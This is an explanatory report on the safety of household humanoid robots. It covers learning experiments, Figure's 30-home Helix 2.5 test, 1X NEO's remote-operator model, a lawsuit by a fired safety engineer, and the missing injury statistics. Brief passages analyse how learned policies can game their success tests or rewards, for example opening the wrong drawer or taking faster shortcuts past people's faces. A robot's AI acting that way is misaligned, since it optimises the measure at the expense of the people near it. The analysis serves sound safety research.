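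The model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A one-second delay matters a great deal if a child reaches for the cup of tea in the robot's hand, though hardly at all when the robot is deciding whether a newspaper is private. A check on the robot itself would be faster but would have to rely on a smaller, less accurate model.

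## Robot learning experiments: practice, demonstration and human correction

A planner can treat "switch on the light" as a single step, but a robot still has to work out where to put its finger, and switches differ from home to home. In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, Nguyen and Kemp (2012) let a PR2, a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, learn this by practising on its own. It practised on two drawers, two ordinary light switches and two rocker switches. Five of these were in a house used for testing new technology on the Georgia Institute of Technology campus, and the sixth was in a laboratory.

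### Practice on switches and drawers

Replaying a recorded movement would have failed most of the time, because the robot typically ended up a couple of centimetres off when it drove back to a recorded spot. Its fingertips were 2 centimetres wide, and a light switch was only 0.8 centimetres wide. The robot therefore had to learn to use its camera images to find the right place to push or pull.

A person first drove the robot to the device, pointed at it with a laser pointer and chose a pair of behaviours, such as switching the light on and off. The robot tried points around the laser spot until it had at least one success and one failure. From these it trained a classifier, which predicts from a patch of the image whether acting there will succeed. For the next try, it chose the point about which the classifier was least certain:

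next point = the x with the smallest |w · φ(x) + b|

Here φ(x) is a numerical description of the image patch, and w and b are numbers the classifier learned. The expression is zero on the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure, so the robot learns the most from a try close to that boundary. After each try, the robot recorded the result, retrained the classifier and chose again. It also repeatedly drove to eight other positions in the room and back, so that it saw the device from slightly different places.

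The behaviours came in pairs because a robot that has opened a drawer can't practise opening it again until something closes it. Nguyen and Kemp call two behaviours complementary if each always leaves the world in a state from which the other can start. The robot could then practise for hours without anyone resetting the room. The condition also has a safety benefit, because it resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a robot be able to return to where it started. It suits switches, drawers and doors, but not tasks whose results can't be reversed, such as pouring milk, cracking an egg or helping someone out of a chair, when the person could fall.

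The robot needed between 51 and 145 tries per behaviour, with a median of 77. Across all twelve behaviours it made 1,045 tries, and 687 of them failed. In the 110 test trials that followed, it succeeded at the first attempt in 100. In the other ten, it added the failure to its data, retrained, and succeeded at the second attempt.

A failure rate of two thirds during practice was tolerable because the robot's actions were limited. Nguyen and Kemp accept that an unrestrained learning system can endanger people. They allowed only a few types of behaviour, in parts of the home that users had designated as safe for learning. The arm also gave way when pushed and used touch to decide when to stop. A failed attempt would therefore usually mean a finger pressing on bare wall or a gripper closing on air.

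The experiment provides little evidence about how safe such practice would be with a family at home. The paper mentions an experimenter, who paused the robot when its batteries ran low, but no residents, and it gives no count of injuries, damage or near misses. Even 1,045 tries without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accident rate as high as about one in 350. At that rate, a robot that does 20 chores a day would have an accident every two or three weeks.

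Nguyen and Kemp suggest that a robot could keep learning for as long as it is in service. This would help it adapt as its body wears and drawers begin to stick. But they discarded what the robot learned in each test trial before the next one, to avoid skewing their statistics, so they didn't measure the effect of months of continued learning.

One of the robot's mistakes shows what could go wrong over those months. The classifier for opening one drawer also marked the handle of the drawer below as a good place to pull. The robot counted a pull as successful if the gripper had moved back at least 10 centimetres while holding something, so it couldn't tell which drawer it had opened. If the lower drawer had held knives, the robot would have recorded opening it as a success and learned to do it. Its test for light switches compared the brightness of the room before and after the movement, so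 a resident who turned on a lamp during the movement could have caused a false success. A robot that practises alone gets better at whatever its success test measures, and that test may not account for the most important harms.

### Moving the falls into a simulator

Letting a real robot practise balancing is far more dangerous than letting it practise using a light switch. A 30 kg humanoid that fell in two thirds of its attempts would soon break itself or hurt somebody. Figure avoided this by training its balance controller in simulation, and says the controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

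Simulation works well for training a neural network controller because a manufacturer knows the masses, joints and motors of its own robot, and can vary the floor and the load at random. However, engineers can't inspect a neural network to find a limit on how far the robot leans, as they could with ordinary code, so they have to rely on tests to gain confidence in the new controller.

People are much harder to simulate than floors. An older man who takes a robot's arm may lean on it steadily, let go halfway or grab it with his full weight when his knee gives way. A toddler may try to climb the robot's leg. A simulator can include such behaviour only if someone has measured it or guessed it.

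Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure's earlier system, Helix 02, carried out an autonomous logistics operation for 200 hours but, despite simulated training, relied on data Figure had collected where the robot would later work. For a home robot, that would mean collecting data in the customer's home.

### Learning from what people do

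Demonstrations reduce exploration because the robot starts with a reasonable way to do the task. The choice of demonstrations also affects what it can do when something goes wrong. A policy trained only on smooth successes has no example to follow when a plate begins to slip. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* explains that the company removed slow, missed and failed attempts from its package-handling data, but kept demonstrations in which the operator recovered from a problem caused by chance rather than operator error.

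Robots can learn from videos of people, which can be recorded without a robot. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested this with tasks that appeared in full only in the human recordings. In one of them, the robot data showed how to place eggs in cartons, and the human data showed how to sort the eggs by colour. The researchers tracked people's hands in three dimensions and trained the model to predict those movements in the same way as a robot's. They report that this nearly doubled performance in settings that only the human data covered, but only when the model had first trained on a sufficiently varied set of robot tasks and scenes.

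Based on the egg task, it seems sensible for people to show a robot what belongs where, and for the robot to learn its hand movements somewhere safer than a family kitchen. But ordinary video doesn't record force or heat. Someone lifting a hot dish feels through the oven glove how long they can hold it, and a carer helping with a sleeve feels when a stiff shoulder has reached its limit. On video, the movement looks equally smooth whether the carer pulled gently or too hard.

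Figure has invested heavily in human video. Its *Project Go-Big* claims that a humanoid learned to navigate homes from human video alone, and describes a partnership with a property company that owns more than 100,000 residential units where people can record themselves. Figure's later *Introducing Index* reports that the company's dataset, Index, had received over 16 million uploaded videos, for which contributors had been paid $15 million. The people in these videos do ordinary housework, so collecting the data adds little physical danger, but it puts cameras into many homes.

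### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how much this helps. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to posts by its chief executive, Adcock (2026), which link to Figure's own account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. "Zero-shot" here means that the robot's training data included neither these homes nor these objects, though the robot had practised the three tasks elsewhere.

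For each task, Figure compared a policy that started from random weights with one that had first trained on Index. Everything else was the same, including the network design, task data and scoring. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the number of whole tasks completed.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
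| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap between the two versions, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The test was stricter than most company demonstrations. According to Infobae, Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and had the attempts scored blind. The robot got no credit for a partly finished task. It used the sofas, beds and work surfaces already in each home, and people scattered the toys and crumpled the towels in no set pattern. But Figure chose the tasks, ran the test and published the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results had not been independently peer reviewed.

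Whole-task scores can make two policies look more different than they are at each step. If a robot has to collect 14 toys and has the same independent chance of success with each, it needs a success rate of about 94% per toy to finish 40% of the time, and about 81% to finish 5% of the time. Pretraining may therefore have cut failures per toy by about two thirds, which produced an eightfold difference in completion rate over 14 toys. The completion rate would fall further in longer chores. At 94% per object, a robot would clear a table of 40 objects without a mistake less than one time in ten.

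These results do not measure safety. Figure stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety reasons. This is a fair way to score housework, but it groups any safety interventions among the better policy's 183 failures with toys left under the sofa and badly folded towels. The 237 successes involved no safety interventions, but the robot could have brushed against a lamp or stepped close to somebody's foot without anyone stopping it.

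The test was also too short to reliably detect rare injuries. The rules allowed one minute per toy, three per towel and four for a bed, so each version worked for at most about 70 hours. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 23 hours, at 95% confidence. Staff were on hand to intervene, but the accounts of the test mention no children or other residents, so the robot worked around few of the people it could hurt.

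Figure also reports that Helix 2.5 corrected its own mistakes more often, for example by stepping back to get a better position or walking round the whole bed to fix a fold. This is useful, but it adds movements that the person watching may not expect. Stepping backwards is dangerous if a toddler is behind the robot, a risk that doesn't arise in an empty rental.

The most encouraging result for exploration may come from a smaller comparison, in which Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy on the same task with half as much task data, even though the earlier policy had trained in the place where Figure tested it. Experience from elsewhere can apparently replace at least some on-site learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns in a review of robot capabilities against assuming such transfer unless an experiment has explicitly shown it. Figure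 has shown it for three tasks, none of which involves touching a person, handling heat or using a blade.

The robot did not learn during the test, because Figure used one fixed policy per task in all 30 homes. Figure also did not use the results to choose those policies. The experiment therefore supports selling a robot whose policy stays fixed between updates, but it does not show whether the robot can safely keep learning in a customer's home. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics yet.

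### When a person takes over

Practice can fix errors that remain after a robot learns from demonstrations, and a human supervisor can make that practice safer. The supervisor watches the robot try a task and takes control when it starts to make a mistake. The correction prevents the mistake and becomes training data.

In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a system of this kind, HIL-SERL, on tasks that included inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard, assembling flat-pack furniture and flipping an object in a pan. The system stores the corrections with the initial demonstrations, and keeps a second store of everything the robot has tried. Each training step draws equally from the two, so the person's examples still shape the policy as the robot's failures accumulate. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the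 robot succeeded almost every time. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as the comparison methods and worked 1.8 times as fast.

The operator had to take over less and less as training went on. This is promising and may mean that the policy became safer, but the operator may also have become more patient, or the robot may have stopped entering situations that worried the operator. Operators also intervene to save time, for instance when the robot has missed a socket for the third time. The intervention log only needs to contain the better movement to serve as training data, but if researchers also recorded the reason for each intervention, it would come close to a record of near misses.

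The experiment used robot arms at laboratory workstations with a trained operator, and its main results are success rates and speed, not injuries. The robots also learned before the final tests, not in service. In a home, the supervisor would need to react quickly. If they take three quarters of a second to respond, a robot hand moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 19 centimetres before the correction begins. At 1 metre per second, it travels 75 centimetres. Human correction therefore protects people well only while the robot moves slowly or keeps its distance, and for a remote operator, the connection adds further delay.

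Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied similar ideas to a large vision-language-action model. In November 2025 it announced π\*0.6, trained with RECAP, the method that more than doubled throughput on the hardest tasks. The robots practise with a fixed policy while people correct some of their mistakes. The company then retrains the model on all the recordings and sends the robots out with the new version. Because learning happens in rounds, the company can test each version before people live with it.

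RECAP scores an attempt with a simple rule:

reward = −1 for each step, 0 at the end if the task succeeded, and a large penalty if it failed

RECAP compares the result of each action with the predicted result, so the robot can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The predicted score drops at about the moment an attempt goes wrong. The robot learns from human corrections how to recover from mistakes, and the predictions help it avoid them.

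The reward measures only time and success. An arm that takes a shortcut past someone's face saves time and earns a better score, unless a person intervenes or counts the attempt as a failure. A robot may finish sooner because it pauses and fumbles less, which is harmless, but it may also move faster, and doubling an arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. A maker that uses such a reward in homes needs to limit speed and distance from people, either outside the learned policy or through the score.

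Physical Intelligence ran a robot for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a home that was new to it. These runs show that the robot can work for hours, but they are far too short to estimate how often it would hurt someone. The published results cover throughput and failed tasks, not contact with people.

### Counting harm during training

SafeVLA, which researchers at Peking University presented in 2025, includes harm in the training objective. It uses a constrained Markov decision process to limit safety violations on average. The researchers built simulated homes with situations likely to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as fragile objects close to the robot's path and dangerous equipment within reach. The policy practised in these homes, and each violation counted towards the limit.

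In tests, SafeVLA scored about 84% lower than the best earlier method on a cumulative measure of safety violations and completed slightly more tasks. So constraints don't have to make a robot less useful, at least when the original policy caused avoidable accidents, because a robot that stops knocking things over may also complete tasks more often.

Unlike most of the experiments above, this one measured violations directly. This was possible because the homes were simulated and had nobody in them, and the policy could break objects repeatedly and learn from each mistake. After training, violations remained at about a sixth of their original level. That result would be excellent if the remaining violations were mostly scraped furniture, but poor if they mostly involved hot pans near people. Learned caution like this may also weaken in the next round of training, whereas a separate filter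 would not.

### Filters on humanoid robots

SPARK, a toolbox that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2025, lets engineers compare safety filters on a humanoid, both in simulation and on a real Unitree G1. The filters, which include control barrier functions, follow fixed rules and don't learn from use. Users can set how cautious a filter is, and the benchmark measures task performance and collision avoidance, so researchers can see how much performance drops as the safety margin grows. In the hardware tests, SPARK gets the positions of obstacles from a headset or a motion-capture system, which provides better information than a home robot's own cameras would. The G1 trials were short demonstrations under researchers' supervision and did not measure injury rates.

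How much a filter interferes with the task depends heavily on its threshold setting. Nakamura and colleagues' simulation showed that a slightly stricter threshold can leave most attempts unfinished. A filter that looks acceptable in a benchmark could therefore become useless after a small adjustment, or its maker could be tempted to loosen it after complaints about slow service.

A safety filter's intervention rate is hard to interpret on its own. A filter that checks the robot 100 times a second and changes 0.1% of its movements would make six changes a minute. Those six might be one smooth slowdown lasting a few hundredths of a second, or six separate swerves away from a child. A useful report would group consecutive changes into events, count the events per hour, and give the distance to the nearest person and the outcome of the task. It would also include the times when the filter should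 have acted and didn't, which requires an independent measurement, such as cameras on the ceiling.

Filters can also distort what a robot learns. Suppose the policy proposes moving a cup of tea at 0.8 metres per second, but the filter slows it to 0.2 because someone is close, and nothing spills. If the system records the proposed speed with the good result, the policy learns that 0.8 was fine and will come to depend on the filter to slow it down. Engineers have to record the movement the robot actually made. They can also add a small penalty each time the filter intervenes, so that the policy learns to stay away from the limit, but the robot may then learn to avoid people even when its task is to hand them a cup.

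### What a robot still has to learn at home

A company can do most of the dangerous exploration outside customers' homes. A robot can learn balance in simulation, the order of steps in a chore from human video, and folding or gripping through early attempts in laboratories and empty rented homes. The Helix 2.5 results make this more plausible than it was a year ago, because they suggest that a robot can arrive with a usable version of some chores instead of starting out in the customer's home by failing two thirds of the time.

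A robot can learn some facts only in the customer's home, such as where the light switches are, which drawer sticks and which cupboard belongs to the lodger. It can learn many of these by asking or looking, but it has to learn others by trying things. Nguyen and Kemp's limits are a good model for this, allowing only a few gentle, reversible actions in places the household has chosen. The robot could also practise when everyone is out. Epoch AI points out that a household robot that works while its owner is away could be five times slower without losing its value, and the same applies to practice. At two minutes a try, the median behaviour in the 2012 study would take about two and a half hours to learn. Drawers and switches are well suited to practice in an empty house, but stoves and taps are not, because a mistake could cause a fire or flood with nobody there to notice.

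However, a robot can learn to help a particular person only while that person is present. It has to learn how she stands up from her chair, how much help she wants and what she does when she loses her balance. Makers can first prepare the robot with simulations, dummies and trained volunteers. They can then begin slowly, with a carer holding her other arm, and let the robot adjust only a few things, such as its speed and the height of its hand, within limits that experts have tested. We don't yet know whether this is safe enough, because none of these experiments let a robot learn around the people it was supposed to care for and recorded what happened to them.

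## Field evidence: robots in homes, reported accidents and users' views

Records from occupied homes could show how often a learning robot hurts the people it lives with, but hardly any exist because few people live with a humanoid yet. Companies have announced orders, home trials and mass production, and press reports sometimes present all three as proof that humanoids already work in homes.

### Orders, trials and deliveries

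1X began taking orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offered the robot for $20,000 with delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with later delivery. Customers in the United States will receive it first, followed by those in other countries from 2027. In April 2026, *NEO Factory* (1X, 2026) reported that customers had reserved 10,000 robots, a full year's planned production, in five days.

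Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), these reservations are deposits for a place on a waiting list, not sales, and customers can get the money back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy. 1X promises no date for the invitation and may cancel a pre-order for any reason. Market Business News gives the deposit as $200, so 10,000 deposits come to $2 million, whereas 10,000 robots at full price would cost $200 million. The reservations therefore show a lot of interest, but not how many people will let a robot into their home. The terms also describe the product information on 1X's website as a general illustration, not a warranty, so a customer who reserves a NEO for its safety features has no firm promise of them yet.

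1X has started home trials with its own staff. In April, the company said employees would get the first robots from its factory in Hayward, California, to speed up development and testing in homes. Employees make good early testers because they understand the robot and can report faults directly to the people who built it. But they are working adults, so the trials probably include few frail people who live alone. 1X's account of the programme includes no figures for hours of use, falls or injuries. It mentions a laboratory that has put the robot through more than 20 million test cycles, but such tests reveal worn parts and don't show whether the robot notices a child.

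There appear to be no confirmed deliveries to paying households so far. 1X promised to ship the first robots in 2026. In the autumn, Market Business News still reported the delivery dates as company plans, and Smartmania said buyers were waiting.

Figure is at an earlier stage with Figure 03, the robot it introduced for household chores in October 2025. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq reports that late that year Figure placed it in homes for alpha testing, the first trials of an unfinished product. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* lists it among the humanoids now in mass production, but a company can mass-produce a robot for factories or for its own tests. In September, when Figure published its results from 30 homes, Gulf News pointed out that consumers still couldn't buy the robot.

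The Mondaq article goes further, claiming that many humanoids are consumer products "being used in homes today". The record for NEO and Figure 03 doesn't support this. The article also says that the Chinese company Unitree has begun shipping its R1, which costs $4,900. Some R1s may well be in homes, but their owners could have bought them for fun or research, and neither use would tell us much about housework or care.

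Robots that reach homes later may be more dangerous than NEO. Live Science reports that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng has started mass-producing IRON, a 65 kg humanoid that can move at about 2 metres per second, and expects its robots to help with domestic chores one day. At full speed, IRON would have more than four times the kinetic energy of a walking NEO. Even an excellent safety record for NEO would therefore not show that IRON is safe around a toddler.

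### A robot that comes with a human operator

1X tries to reconcile learning with protection by selling a robot, NEO, that can do a few tasks alone and supplying a person for the rest. According to Jang and colleagues, NEO can from the first day open the door for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. Owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, the owner books a session with a remote operator, whom 1X calls an Expert.

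The operator completes the chore and also produces training data. In a podcast interview reported by Xataka, Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, described a "pyramid" of data. When the robot's own policy fails, an operator takes over, and the recording of the operator's actions goes to the top of the pyramid because of its high quality. Børnich hopes for a fully autonomous robot but thinks teleoperation will never disappear, since it lets people act in places where they can't be.

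This arrangement spares the family most of the robot's trial and error, but an operator can't prevent every accident. Smartmania describes an early trial by a journalist in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water, spent two minutes folding one piece of clothing and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements. A remote operator probably can't feel the robot begin to tip and has to rely on its balance software to recover. Newer software may have made the robot steadier.

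Smartmania reports that owners, as well as 1X employees, can steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. A son in another city could load his mother's dishwasher, for example. He would know her kitchen better than a stranger would, but he might have no training in how the robot moves or where it can trap a hand.

It is unclear how much NEO can do without an operator. The Mondaq article puts its autonomy at 60–70% but gives no source or definition, and 1X's launch announcement mentions only "basic tasks". An autonomy percentage means little without a definition. If NEO did nine two-minute chores alone and then cooked dinner with 42 minutes of help from an operator, it would be autonomous for 90% of the chores but only 30% of the time. Neither percentage measures safety, because the robot could spill hot soup with or without an operator's help.

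### What NEO's limits cost

The owner has to schedule each session and then approve the operator's access by voice or on a phone. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports that owners can also set the hours in which operators may take control. These rules keep strangers out but delay help. If NEO gets stuck on the landing at night, an operator presumably can't free it until the owner wakes up and approves a session. Voice approval protects a household only if the robot can tell the owner from a visitor or a child.

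Rings of light at NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected. People in the room can then see that someone is controlling the robot if they know what the colour means, but a guest or someone with dementia may not know. The light also doesn't indicate every transfer of data. According to Smartmania, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while it works on its own, although the company is not supposed to store it there.

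1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, but BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the operator can also hear through the robot's microphones, so an argument or a call to the doctor remains audible. Blurring might also increase the physical danger. An operator who can't see a child's face may not notice that the child is frightened, and one who sees the whole child as a blur may not notice fingers on the edge of a drawer. The risk depends on how much the software hides. Smartmania says that it blurs people, while Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, mentions only faces.

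Accounts of the closed rooms differ too. Oitzman describes them as zones "where the robot will never go", in which case NEO could never clean a closed bathroom or bring a towel to someone who had fallen beside the bath. Ynetnews says the ban applies when an operator controls the robot. In that case, NEO could still clean the bathroom by itself, but it could also slip on wet tiles and fall onto someone. Buyers need to know which description is correct, because only a complete ban protects them from being injured by the robot as well as from being watched by the operator.

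NEO is initially banned from cooking. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich says that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, which rules out some of the worst kitchen accidents. This restriction can't be entirely due to a lack of strength, since Jang and colleagues claim that the 30 kg robot can lift more than 68 kg and carry 25 kg.

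The ban also affects chores other than cooking. A dishwasher usually contains knives and, just after it finishes, hot plates. Someone may have to take out the knives and wait for the plates to cool before NEO can put the dishes away. The robot would also need to recognise a hot plate, which an ordinary camera can't distinguish from a cold one. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* adds that NEO isn't meant for outdoor use, so it can't take the rubbish to the kerb. Customers' robots won't produce any training data on cooking, so if 1X wants to allow it later, the company will have to find that data elsewhere, such as in videos of people or a test kitchen.

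Owners can also limit what 1X learns from their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's promise that customers "can always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. Ynetnews, however, quotes Børnich as saying that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data. A single household loses little by opting out, since it can still receive updates trained on everyone else's data, but if most households opt out, the robot will improve more slowly. A household with unusual equipment, such as a patient hoist or a stairlift, may lose more by opting out, because few other homes have it.

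Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, completely removing its influence is virtually impossible. A customer who opts out after a year may stop future recordings without undoing what the model learned from earlier ones.

An earlier household robot shows how such recordings can cause harm. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to the recording. Smartmania recounts that contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures for training, and that some workers shared them in closed groups on social media. One picture showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the company that managed the labelling said the sharing broke their contracts. A humanoid with cameras at eye level, microphones and the ability to open doors could record far more.

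### A collapse at a robot show

The best-known failures of humanoids have happened in front of audiences. A columnist for Mint describes one at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, where a humanoid lost its remote connection during a demonstration and fell on its back. Its limbs then moved as if it were having a seizure, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

The account is secondhand evidence at best. The column doesn't name the robot or its maker and cites no investigation, so the lost connection may not be the real cause. It mentions no injuries. Still, the event is plausible, and it is directly relevant to homes because the technicians had trouble switching the robot off. An 80-year-old living alone could hardly pin it down, and would risk being struck if she tried.

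The columnist wants every home humanoid to have a physical switch that cuts power to its motors without depending on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software. Cutting power would make a standing robot fall, but it is usually the right response once the robot is on its back. The maker could therefore fit a switch that lets a standing robot lower itself before the power goes off, but cuts power immediately if the robot is already on the floor. The switch would also have to be within reach when the robot is lying on top of it, or work from a separate handset.

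1X says NEO keeps its balance with an onboard computer, so a lost connection should matter less. But if the connection drops during a remote session, NEO might be holding one end of a mattress or steadying a person. The onboard software would then have to finish or abandon a task that it didn't start and may not know how to do. A demonstration of NEO working on its own wouldn't test this handover.

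TechRadar also mentions a humanoid called Idol that fell on its face at its public debut in Russia. Such falls become known because somebody was filming, while a fall in an empty hallway leaves no public record unless the owner or the maker reports it.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Most of what the public has heard about dangerous behaviour by a home humanoid comes from a dispute between Figure and Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety until it dismissed him in September 2025. He sued Figure on 21 November in the federal district court for Northern California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

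*Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) gives more of the allegations. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door. He claims that he presented a safety plan to two potential investors and that Figure "gutted" it in the same month that the investment round closed.

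A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would refute his allegations in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. He wants damages and a jury trial.

These reports date from the first days after the filing, when no court had examined the evidence. The allegations require different kinds of evidence. Impact measurements could settle whether the robot can hit hard enough to break a skull, if both sides agree on the test method. Maintenance records or photographs could confirm the damage to the refrigerator. To decide whether Figure weakened its safety plan, a court would have to examine documents and determine what people meant by them. A jury could decide whether Figure dismissed Gruendel unfairly without deciding how dangerous the robots are, so a verdict for Figure would not necessarily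 mean that his warnings were wrong.

Even if the force measurements are accurate, they may not apply to Figure 03, the robot that Figure wants to put in homes. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that, according to the filing, the tests used Figure 02. Figure 03 has foam-padded limbs, which should soften a blow, but how much depends on the foam's thickness and the arm's speed. The contact tests showed that many robots could break a bone if nothing limited their speed. A family therefore needs to know what prevents Figure 03 from moving that fast near a person, including during a malfunction like the one Gruendel describes.

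The case also shows a weakness in relying on a company's own safety tests. Gruendel had access to results that outsiders couldn't see, and the public learned of his concerns only because he lost his job and sued. Figure may be right about his performance, but without the measurements or an independent test of the same robot, outsiders can't tell whether his warnings were justified.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

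Researchers cannot calculate how many injuries humanoids cause per hour of work in homes because they have neither the number of injuries nor the number of hours worked.

Even the number of robots in use is uncertain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only the low thousands were really working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. If 2,000 were working, dividing the number of injuries by all 20,000 would give a tenth of the injury rate per working robot.

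A few companies publish operating hours for individual projects. According to Market Business News, BMW reports that Figure 02 worked for about 1,250 hours in a ten-month pilot at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Even if the robot injured nobody, its true rate could be as high as one injury in about 420 hours, at 95% confidence. The factory had also put up extra barriers and partitions, so an injury-free pilot would be better evidence that the barriers worked than that the robot behaves safely near people in a home, where a child can walk straight up to it.

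Injuries are as hard to count as hours. The lawyer writing on Mondaq says no coherent American framework governs home humanoids. Makers may have to report some serious defects under general product law, but they may have no duty to publish every bruise, fall or near miss. Owners might not report them either, especially if they blame themselves for leaving a toy in the robot's path. The fault behind a harmless stumble may later cause a serious injury, such as a broken hip.

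Databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem, because they count news stories that meet their definitions. *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies Gruendel's lawsuit as an "incident", although its AI-generated explanation says that the harm had not yet occurred. A total of such entries would count a court filing as an injury and omit a toddler's cut that the parents covered with a plaster and told nobody about.

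Most of the known accidents also happened outside homes. The 126 events that Wen collected all involved industrial tasks, and the robots in Beijing and Russia fell in front of audiences. Neither setting has people sleeping on a sofa or crawling under a table, as a home might.

The first deliveries will provide safety evidence, but slowly. Suppose 1X delivers 1,000 robots, each works two hours a day, and the company installs a new policy after 30 days. The old policy will have worked for 60,000 hours. If nobody was hurt, its true injury rate could still be as high as one per 20,000 hours, at 95% confidence. In 10,000 homes with the same daily use, that would mean up to 365 injuries a year. After the update, 1X might have to start counting injury-free hours again from zero.

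A useful incident record would include the software version, the hours of use, whether a person was controlling the robot, and who was nearby. It would also have separate categories for injuries, falls, and cases in which somebody stopped the robot in time. 1X could collect much of this now in its employees' homes. Publishing it would inform customers better than more demonstration videos would.

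### What people say they want

In most surveys, people give their views on robots they have never lived with. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learned skills from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 people who answered, 409 (47%) were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, while 340 (39%) called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 73 said it was what they had always dreamed of, and 48 were happy to let the robot train in their home.

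The sample is poor. Fewer than two in a thousand of TechRadar's nearly half a million WhatsApp followers answered, and those with strong opinions were probably the most likely to respond. The largest group chose an answer that combined doubt about data with enthusiasm for help with housework, so it is hard to know what they would accept. But even among people interested enough in technology to follow the site, few agreed without reservations.

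The same people might behave differently with a robot in the house. Some who worry about cameras may stop noticing them after a week, while others who feel relaxed about them may unplug the robot when it first enters the bedroom. Lance Ulanoff, who wrote the TechRadar article, once upset his family by driving a remote-controlled robot around their home, even though he was the one looking through its camera. One family's reaction proves little, but they were reacting to a robot that was actually in their home.

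Interviews about care describe people's worries in more detail. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, caregivers, therapists and relatives feared that residents might fall or be frightened. These people know how residents stand up, what confuses them and how quickly a walk can end in a fall. An engineer who listened to them might add a rule that the robot must never approach a resident from behind. But their fears are predictions, and interviews cannot show whether residents would fall more often with a robot than with a busy member of staff.

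Studies in which older people use a robot can provide stronger evidence. Market Business News describes a 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing* that brought together 41 studies of robots in later life. The studies covered emotional support, communication and physical assistance, and health management. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety.

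These benefits may not extend to a humanoid that does housework. A small robot on a table can keep someone company or remind them to drink without being able to knock them over. A review that combines such different uses may show that robots can help older people without showing whether the benefit of a walking robot is worth its additional risk. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who live with a humanoid to similar people who receive the same help another way, and record falls as well as mood.

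1X will soon be able to observe what customers do instead of asking them. It could count how many owners close the bathroom to the robot, how many opt out of sharing data, and how many stop booking operators after the first month. The company would have to interpret these figures carefully, because an owner who leaves every room open may trust the robot or may never have found the setting.

### Protection that the user doesn't want

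Limits that protect people can also take choices away from them, and they most restrict those who depend on the robot for things they can't do themselves. If NEO won't carry hot drinks, an able adult can still make tea and carry it to the sofa, but someone who can't lift a kettle has to wait for a carer or go without.

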